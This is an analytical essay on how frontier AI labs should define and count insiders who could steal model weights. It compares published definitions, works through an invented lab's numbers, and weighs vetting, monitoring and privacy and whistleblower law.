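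Counting people by what they can access would be more informative than any of the labels above, but the proposed count includes only employees and contractors. Suppose 40 employees and 10 contractors at a lab can access the weights, and 200 administrators at its cloud providers could read them in memory. The lab would correctly report 50 people under the proposal, omitting four-fifths of those in a position to steal the model. A regulator could fix this by asking labs to count everyone who can access the weights, regardless of employer.

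### The eight cases

The table applies four of these wordings to the eight people. Someone missing from the second column may still be covered as an outside attacker or through rules on suppliers. The table omits OpenAI's phrase and the Californian one because they include everyone, so they would not distinguish between the eight people.

| Wording | Insiders | Unclear | Left out or placed elsewhere |
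|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, level 3: "insider threats (e.g., company employees)" | A | D, H | B, C, E, F, G |
| Anthropic, May 2025: "internal employees", except those who can reach systems that process the weights | None | D | A (probably), B, C, E, F, G, H |
| EU code: employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights | A and D, if they could | F, G, H | B, C, E |
| Delaney and colleagues: "employees or contractors with privileged access" | A, D | E, F, G, H | B, C |

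Anthropic's row is the most surprising because the footnote excludes the engineer serving notice (A), the most ordinary insider of the eight. She is excluded because she works on the training code and can probably request access to systems that process the weights. The wording fits an employee in sales or finance much better than any of the eight.

All four wordings leave out the person who has left but still has a working token (B) and the former researcher (C), because they describe only people who currently work for the lab. The omission is less serious for B. At level 3, RAND forbids persistent access to the weights and requires people to renew their permissions, so a forgotten token for the weights should expire on its own.

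### The record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by independent experts led by Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed public theft of model weights up to December 2025. The 2026 incidents have not clearly changed that. OpenAI said it had no indication that Abdulrahman Alfozan took any weights, and the people who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview could use the model but are not known to have copied it.

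By 2024 RAND knew that the weights of one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA appeared on a public forum about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's models.

In both cases, the developer had deliberately given the weights to outsiders, and in Mistral's case the leaker worked for a customer. Whether this counts as theft depends on how one describes someone who is allowed to have a file but not to pass it on. Two cases are too few to show how often such leaks happen, and a lab that guards its weights closely wouldn't share them this freely. Still, a framework that counted only employees as insiders would not have covered the Mistral leak.

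The lack of confirmed thefts is also weak evidence that none has happened, because copying is hard to notice. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

The reporting rules will not necessarily make thefts public either. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The EU code asks signatories to report any theft of weights to the EU's AI Office within days, even if it hurts no one, but the public may not hear of it.

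### Practice at OpenAI

What a company does can also differ from its published framework. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some of those staff concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

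One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity once offered some protection because a thief would have had trouble finding anything, but an AI agent can now search it quickly.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that its main repository does not contain model weights. According to one source, a senior executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, before OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room.

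AsiaOne also reports that Alfozan was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His case shows why a category like "state-compromised insiders" is hard to apply. Two months after his arrest, prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government, and nobody outside the case can say whether he was. A security team would have known even less while the recorder was still running, so it cannot choose defenses based on who is backing a suspect.

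### Hiring from intelligence services

AI labs are nevertheless preparing for state espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. OpenAI has also installed turnstiles and closed off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

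These measures suit people who come to the office, such as an engineer serving notice, an agency contractor or an embedded evaluator. A turnstile at a California office doesn't restrict what a cloud administrator in another state or a data worker in another country can access.

Anthropic told investors that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and that it expects more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A check at hiring might catch a false applicant, but it would not catch an honest employee who is threatened later.

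### The case for clearances

In the United States, people who handle secret government information need a security clearance, which involves a government background investigation and continued checks. Gekker and colleagues include "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" among the things labs and governments should build together. They argue that labs face state threats that no company can handle alone. Vetting is not among their ten highest priorities.

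RAND had already suggested something similar for level 4. Everyone with access to a lab's internal systems would come under a program like the one for classified information. Those with direct access to the weights would face checks like those of the US Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people who work with nuclear weapons.

The main argument for government vetting is that an employer can call referees and check criminal records but cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service. A shared scheme would also let someone who works for several labs, such as a visiting evaluator or an administrator whose machines hold the labs' models, go through one thorough investigation instead of several shallow ones.

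Clearances have failed in well-known cases. RAND's examples of insiders include Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from within US intelligence for well over a decade, and Robert Hanssen, whom the FBI considered the most damaging spy in its history. Both worked for agencies that vet people far more thoroughly than any company can.

A scheme modeled on US clearances would also exclude many of the people who build the models, because those clearances generally require citizenship. The export controls that Anthropic faced in June 2026 had a similar effect on its foreign employees. A scheme for AI labs could admit foreign researchers and investigate them individually, but investigators would depend partly on records held by other governments, some of which might want the weights.

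## Which boundary suits a frontier AI lab

Before a lab can vet or monitor its insiders, it has to decide who they are. It could count only its employees, everyone with current access, everyone who has ever had access, or everyone who knows something damaging. Instead of drawing one boundary, it could also work out who can reach each asset.

A good boundary includes the people who can do the harm, and only people the lab can act on. It doesn't take away more of their privacy, time or freedom than the risk justifies. It also makes a manager at the lab or an outside employer answerable for each person.

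### An invented lab

The lab and all the numbers in this example are invented. The lab wants to protect its model weights, so it counts the people who are able to read or copy them, whether or not they have permission.

| Group | People | People with a path to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3,000 | 200 |
| Contractors | 1,000 | 20 |
| Former employees | 900 | 3 |
| Data vendors' workers | 10,000 | 0 |
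| Cloud and data-center staff | 150 | 150 |
| Outside evaluators | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 15,062 | 379 |

The three former employees hold tokens that nobody cancelled. The 150 cloud and data-center staff look after the machines that run the model, so all of them have a path to its weights. The data vendors' workers see the model's answers but cannot reach the weights.

| Boundary | People covered | Paths covered | Covered people who have a path |
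|---|---|---|---|
| Employees only | 3,000 | 200 (53%) | 6.7% |
| Live access to anything | 14,165 | 379 (100%) | 2.7% |
| Ever had access to anything | 15,062 | 379 (100%) | 2.5% |
| Path to the weights | 379 | 379 (100%) | 100% |

The second row assumes that the other 897 former employees no longer have any access. The table leaves out the knowledge boundary because the lab has no record of what people know.

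### Employees only

The case for counting only employees as insiders is that a security program should cover only people it can act on, and an employer can vet, monitor and discipline its own staff directly. Every employee also has a manager, so it is clear who is responsible.

Both premises are reasonable, but they don't justify limiting the boundary to employees, because a lab can act on other people too. It can cancel a former employee's token in minutes, and it can sign a contract that lets it have a technician removed from its work. A program that covers only employees misses 179 of the 379 paths, including the three that would be easiest to close.

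Other departments could look after those 179 people, with procurement handling the cloud providers and the policy team handling the evaluators, but only if those departments know who can reach the weights. Nobody has given them the job of finding out.

### Anyone with live access

Nobody can copy the weights without working access, and a lab can list and withdraw that access. If both premises hold, there is good reason to count everyone with working access as an insider. In the example, this boundary includes all 379 paths.

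It does so only if "access" means what people are able to do. If it means permission, the boundary excludes the three token holders, and also the 150 provider staff if the lab argues that it never authorized them to read its data. That leaves 226 paths, or 60 percent. A lab that chooses this boundary should therefore define access by ability.

A boundary based on current access excludes someone who copied files before leaving. This gap matters less than it seems, because counting her as an insider would not recover the files, and the lab would still need a lawyer and its logs from before she left.

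The boundary's main weakness is that it treats everyone alike. Seven in ten of the people it covers work for data vendors and have no way to reach the weights. The lab would waste money and needlessly intrude on 10,000 people if it checked these workers as thoroughly as its engineers, but it would leave the weights exposed if it checked its engineers as lightly as these workers.

### Anyone who has ever had access

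Some researchers count people who have left an organization as insiders. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of the field, quotes Greitzer and Frincke's definition, which covers anyone "currently or at one time authorized" to use an organization's systems, data or network. The reasoning is that people who leave may keep passwords, copies and knowledge, and that an organization can never be sure it has closed off all their access.

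In the example, counting every former employee as an insider adds 897 people to the live-access list without adding any access paths. The lab doesn't need to watch all 900 to find the three with working tokens, even though it doesn't know in advance who they are. It can search its systems for any credential whose owner no longer works there, without learning anything about anyone's private life.

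The list also never gets shorter. If 300 people leave each year, it will have 3,900 former employees in ten years, more than the lab's present staff. None of them has a manager at the lab, and most owe it only confidentiality.

Monitoring more people puts more innocent people under suspicion. If monitoring wrongly flags 1 percent of the people it covers each year, it would flag about 150 innocent people under the ever-had-access boundary, but only about four if it covered just those with a path to the weights.

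### Anyone with damaging knowledge

This is the only one of the four single lines designed to count the former researcher (C) as an insider because of the valuable methods she still remembers after her accounts close. However, a lab can't inspect or erase people's memories, so it can't reliably draw up a list of these insiders and could do little with one.

In *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (2010), Bishop, Engle and colleagues try to avoid a separate knowledge test by treating knowledge as a form of access. Their example is a password, which is useless to someone who doesn't know which organization's server accepts it. The approach works well for passwords and unfixed weaknesses, but less well for a training method, which a competitor can use without access to the lab's systems.

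Compartments let the lab act earlier, but the lab can practically record who has learned what only for individual methods. The knowledge test therefore works best as part of a boundary that the lab draws separately for each asset.

### Status by degree

Matt Bishop, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, and Carrie Gates, then a researcher at the software company CA, proposed such a boundary in their 2008 paper *Defining the Insider Threat*. They had noticed that a single RAND workshop report defined an insider in two incompatible ways, as a trusted person and as anyone with access, privilege or knowledge. They concluded that a person is an insider only "with respect to access to some data or resource X".

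In their example, Alice and Bob both work remotely for an organization. Bob has more privileges than Alice on some systems and fewer on others, so which of them is more of an insider depends on the system. If the worry is that printed documents might leave the building, the janitor is an insider and Alice and Bob are not.

The method, as Bishop and Gates developed it with several colleagues, goes roughly like this:

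1. List the resources that matter, each with a kind of access that could harm it. Backup tapes, for example, go with the ability to carry them away.
2. Group the kinds of access that one attack would need. Stealing the chief executive's email on paper takes both permission to read it and a printer within reach.
3. Have senior executives and security staff agree on how much damage each group of accesses could do.
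4. Find everyone who has all the access in a group, including contractors, outsourced workers, cleaners and visitors.
5. Rank people by the value of what they can reach, whatever their job titles.

Part of the ranking needs no judgment. If Tom can reach everything Angie can and more, he ranks above her. If each can reach something the other can't, their ranking depends on the values from the third step. Mathematicians call the first kind of ranking a partial order, because it leaves some pairs of people unranked.

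*We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) considers an imaginary company that writes software for recording land ownership. It scores people from 0 to 100 in relation to the danger that someone will secretly alter the code. A system administrator who can reach the servers and the backups scores 75, while the company's president, who can reach only the backups, scores 70. A developer in Moscow scores 60, and so does his wife, because she can use his computer at home. The janitor who sweeps the machine room scores 50.

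The wife has no job at the company and no permission to use anything there, so no affiliation test would count her as an insider. The method used to score her is also broad enough to apply equally to a houseguest.

#### Where the extra access comes from

The same researchers explain why people can often do more than their organization intends. An organization's real policy can depend on purpose. For example, Mary may read medical records only to compile statistics. A computer cannot check her purpose, so it enforces a simpler rule that Mary's account may read the records. Somebody then has to configure that rule on a particular system, which may have flaws. Each step can give people rights they would not have under the real policy.

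In their 2010 paper, Bishop and colleagues define an insider as someone whose rights differ between two of these levels. In their example, an employee named Nancy leaves her company for a better job. The personnel department tells the system administrator to disable her account, but he is ill that day and doesn't do it. Nancy is now an insider because the system still gives her rights that she no longer has under the policy.

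This definition fits the former employee whose access token still works (B) better than any of the published schemes, because it depends on the gap between what the lab intends and what its systems allow. Taken literally, it also makes nearly everyone an insider, since no computer can check anyone's purposes. The researchers accept this and say that most people who meet their definition pose little or no threat. The lab therefore needs the ranking to identify those who pose more.

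*Case Studies of an Insider Framework* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2009) gives a clear answer for the cloud administrator (F) too. In its example, a company keeps its customer records with Salesforce. For those records, the paper puts Salesforce's administrators in the same group as the company's own sales staff. The grouping doesn't depend on who employs the administrators or whether the company agreed to their access.

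#### The argument and its difficulties

The argument for status by degree has three premises:

1. The harm a person can do depends on what he or she can reach.
2. The same person can reach some assets and not others, and the assets differ greatly in value.
3. A single label hides both differences, so a security team that relies on it cannot tell whom to deal with first.

If these premises are true, the lab should define insider status for each combination of person and asset. The premises are hard to dispute, and most of the difficulty is in carrying out the method.

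Bishop and colleagues themselves call the search for every potential user "quixotic", because it would mean prying into the lives of the known ones. Before an election in June 2006, for example, some supervisors of poll workers in San Diego County took electronic voting machines home, in some cases for more than a week. Anyone in the house could have tampered with them, and no county could list all those people. The researchers suggest treating each known user as a stand-in for anyone who might get in through her, and keeping the number of known users small. A lab can also keep its weights off any machine that goes home with someone. It then doesn't have to list anyone's family as insiders, although a stolen login could still cause trouble.

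The scores are another weak point. The researchers say the costs in their example are unrealistic, partly because they leave out damage to a company's reputation. A lab would also struggle to decide whether a secret training method is worth 60 or 70, but it doesn't need that precision to see that the weights of its best model matter more than its office floor plan. It does need to consider how hard each path is to use, which the scores leave out. An engineer who can copy a whole model from her desk deserves more attention than a technician who would have to attack the hardware.

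*Database Intrusion Detection Systems (DIDs)* (2020) reports a growing consensus around a different definition from Bishop and Gates's. The definition comes from a 2008 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany that Bishop helped organize, and it describes an insider as someone "legitimately empowered with the right to access, represent, or decide about" one or more of an organization's assets. It mentions assets but still classes everyone as either an insider or an outsider, and the word "legitimately" seems to exclude a former employee who still has a token.

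#### Rules for one asset in practice

Some organizations already draw the insider boundary around a single asset. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* protects the master cryptographic key that lets computers check the internet's address system. It covers staff, contractors and third-party users, and includes a check on whether each person is suitable for their role.

AI companies made a similar promise in their 2023 commitments to the White House, pledging to limit access to weights to people whose jobs require it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored the companies on these pledges, gave no credit for restricting access to code or data, because those are different assets from weights.

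*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, is the most detailed plan of this kind for labs. It would give every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to the most sensitive models and the systems around them. Staff at the lowest level would sign a confidentiality agreement and accept monitoring. At the third level, they would also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. The fourth level adds a requirement to give notice of travel, and the fifth adds restrictions after the person leaves.

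This approach treats insider status as a matter of degree, but it ranks everyone on one scale. A researcher who knows every training method and a technician who can open the servers both have to fit on it, although they put different assets at risk and need different precautions. Separate insider lists for weights and methods would avoid this problem.

The invented lab's list for the weights has 379 names. Suppose that 80 of the lab's 900 former employees know a training method that no competitor has, and that none of the 80 holds a live token. The list correctly leaves them out, because they can't reach the weights. The lab needs a second list for the method, which it can use to remind people of their agreements and to estimate how long the method is likely to stay secret, but not to watch them.

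### What the result depends on

The number of provider staff matters most to the comparison. If the lab adopts confidential computing on every machine and only 10 of the 150 provider staff still have a path, the total falls to 239, and employees account for 84 percent of the paths instead of 53. If the lab instead rents from more hosts and 600 of their staff have a path, employees account for only 24 percent. A lab that encrypts its weights on all its rented machines therefore misses far fewer paths by watching only its own employees than a lab that spreads readable weights across several providers.

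These percentages also depend on every path being equally dangerous. If all 150 provider staff kept their access but each was only a tenth as likely to steal the weights as anyone else with a path, employees would account for 82 percent of the expected thefts. Nobody has good figures for that likelihood, so a lab should be wary of assuming a convenient one.

### Separate answers for separate purposes

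A lab doesn't have to use one boundary for everything. Bishop observed in *The Insider Problem Revisited* (2005) that different definitions of an insider imply different countermeasures. A lab can start with what it wants to do, then decide who should count as an insider for that purpose.

For vetting, the right boundary is the list of paths, plus anyone about to join it. At the invented lab that means 376 people, leaving out the three former employees, who need their tokens cancelled rather than a background check. The lab can vet the 220 employees and contractors itself and require the employers of the other 156 to meet its standard. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Gekker and colleagues say a lab should also check people again when their access changes significantly.

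A lab should base its monitoring on what each system holds, and most closely watch the systems that hold the weights, whoever is using them. At the Dagstuhl seminar summarized in *Countering Insider Threats* (Bishop, Gollmann and colleagues, 2008), Angela Sasse, who studies how people cope with security rules, recommended "control in areas associated with high risk, trust elsewhere". She also wanted honest users on the security team's side, because only people notice a new kind of attack. If a lab treats 10,000 raters as suspects, they are unlikely to tell it when something looks wrong.

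Every firm whose staff touch the lab's assets should have duties under its contract. Under the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) policy* (2021), accredited contractors can sponsor their own employees for security vetting, and in return are expected to manage the risk those employees pose. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security likewise lists the security of external personnel as a separate control, alongside screening. For the most sensitive rooms, Thiergart and colleagues propose that someone with the highest clearance escort vendors' staff at all times. This helps only if the escort understands the work, and Microsoft's digital escorts often did not.

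Incident counts should use the broadest definition of insider, because a lab cannot later add people it left out. Delaney and colleagues suggest reporting every breach of security rules by employees and contractors, whether or not they meant harm. A lab should also include provider staff, evaluators and former employees, and record each person's employer, access and intent separately so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

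#### Complexity and gaps between owners

The obvious drawback is complexity. If the invented lab tracked 12 assets for all 15,062 people, it would have to keep 180,744 statuses correct, and several departments would keep different lists. Nancy kept her access because one department knew she had left but another had to remove it. At a lab with four boundaries, procurement could close a contractor's contract on Friday, the day he finishes, but the security team might not hear about it until Tuesday.

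The computer scientist Michael Huth raised a related problem at Dagstuhl. Organizations often build their access rules by combining smaller rules that people in different places wrote for local needs. The combination can turn an outsider into an insider without anyone deciding to allow it.

A single boundary would be easier to run, but procurement and security would still have to tell each other who had left. A lab can keep the work manageable by making separate lists for only a few assets, such as the weights of its best models and its most valuable methods. For everything else, it can count as an insider anyone who can currently reach the asset. One register should feed all the lists, and each asset should have a named owner who regularly confirms who can reach it. Short lists make this check practical, since a manager can read through 379 names in an afternoon but not 15,062.

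Giving too few people access can also harm a lab. Gekker and colleagues warn that very restrictive personnel security slows research, puts off talented people and creates single points of failure. For example, if only two people can restore a model's weights, the lab can't restore them while both are on holiday, which is also a security risk.

#### The cost to the people covered

Being classed as an insider can bring duties that reach well into private life. Under a UK government vetting guide, contractors' staff must report any new caution or conviction and seek advice before close contact with nationals of certain countries. They may not post details of their clearance or job on sites such as LinkedIn. These duties may be fair for the 20 contractors who can access the weights, but they would be excessive for someone paid by the hour to rate chatbot answers.

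Nationality rules do more harm and are less accurate. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, citing The Information, reports that US officials considered barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. Such a rule would exclude an engineer because of her nationality, regardless of what she can access or has done. The same article describes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, including by helping to vet their staff. This help would at least let a lab judge people individually.

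### Limits on monitoring people whom the lab does not employ

A lab sees little of what staff at its vendors and cloud providers do on their employers' systems, and it has no manager who would notice if one of those workers were angry or in debt.

Some methods can't reasonably be used on a vendor's workers. In 2010 Bishop and colleagues described an attempt to predict insider attacks from twelve warning signs that managers could observe, such as disgruntlement and trouble with anger. The personnel experts who rated the signs agreed only partly about how serious different combinations were, and nobody had checked how common such traits are among employees who never carry out an attack. The researchers warned of false accusations even within a single company. A lab that tried this on a vendor's workers would rely on secondhand impressions of people it had never met.

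Privacy law limits what data a lab may collect. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they want is feasible in California and Illinois. California's consumer privacy act has fully covered workers, including contractors, since 2023. It entitles them to know what a company collects about them and requires the collection to be proportionate. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint or face scan, and people can sue over violations. This applies even to people the company doesn't employ, so a lab that made a vendor's workers log in by face scan could be liable to them directly.

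European law is stricter. A company needs a legal basis for monitoring workers, and regulators doubt that workers can freely consent when they might lose their jobs for refusing. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer whose employer had recorded his online messages, including some to his brother and his fiancée. The Romanian courts had failed to check whether the company had told him beforehand how closely it would watch him.

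Ulrich Flegel, a researcher at the software company SAP, presented a partial answer at Dagstuhl. He proposed replacing the names in audit records with pseudonyms when companies look for fraud in outsourced work. A data vendor could send a lab such records, and the lab could search them for unusual copying without learning who the workers were. The vendor would reveal a name only if the lab found something that justified it. This protects honest workers, but it relies on the vendor to supply complete records.

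Monitoring can also expose people who report wrongdoing. Because SB 53's protections leave out contractors, a contractor whom the lab catches talking to a regulator may have less protection than the employee at the next desk. Other laws reach further:

- The Defend Trade Secrets Act's protection for confidential reports applies to any individual. Companies that leave notice of it out of their confidentiality agreements, including those with contractors, can lose some of the damages they might otherwise win.
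- A Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.
- The European Union's whistleblower directive covers the staff of contractors and suppliers as well as people who have left, if they report breaches of EU law in certain fields.

A lab can reduce the conflict by monitoring the movement of weights and code instead of reading messages. It also needs to limit its use of the right to have a vendor's worker taken off its projects. That right looks harmless in a contract, and it is one of the few quick remedies a lab has against someone it doesn't employ. But the lab could also use it to get rid of a worker who had reported a danger, without dismissing anyone or giving a reason. The lab should have to put its reason for each removal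 in writing, and someone outside the team that requested the removal should review it.
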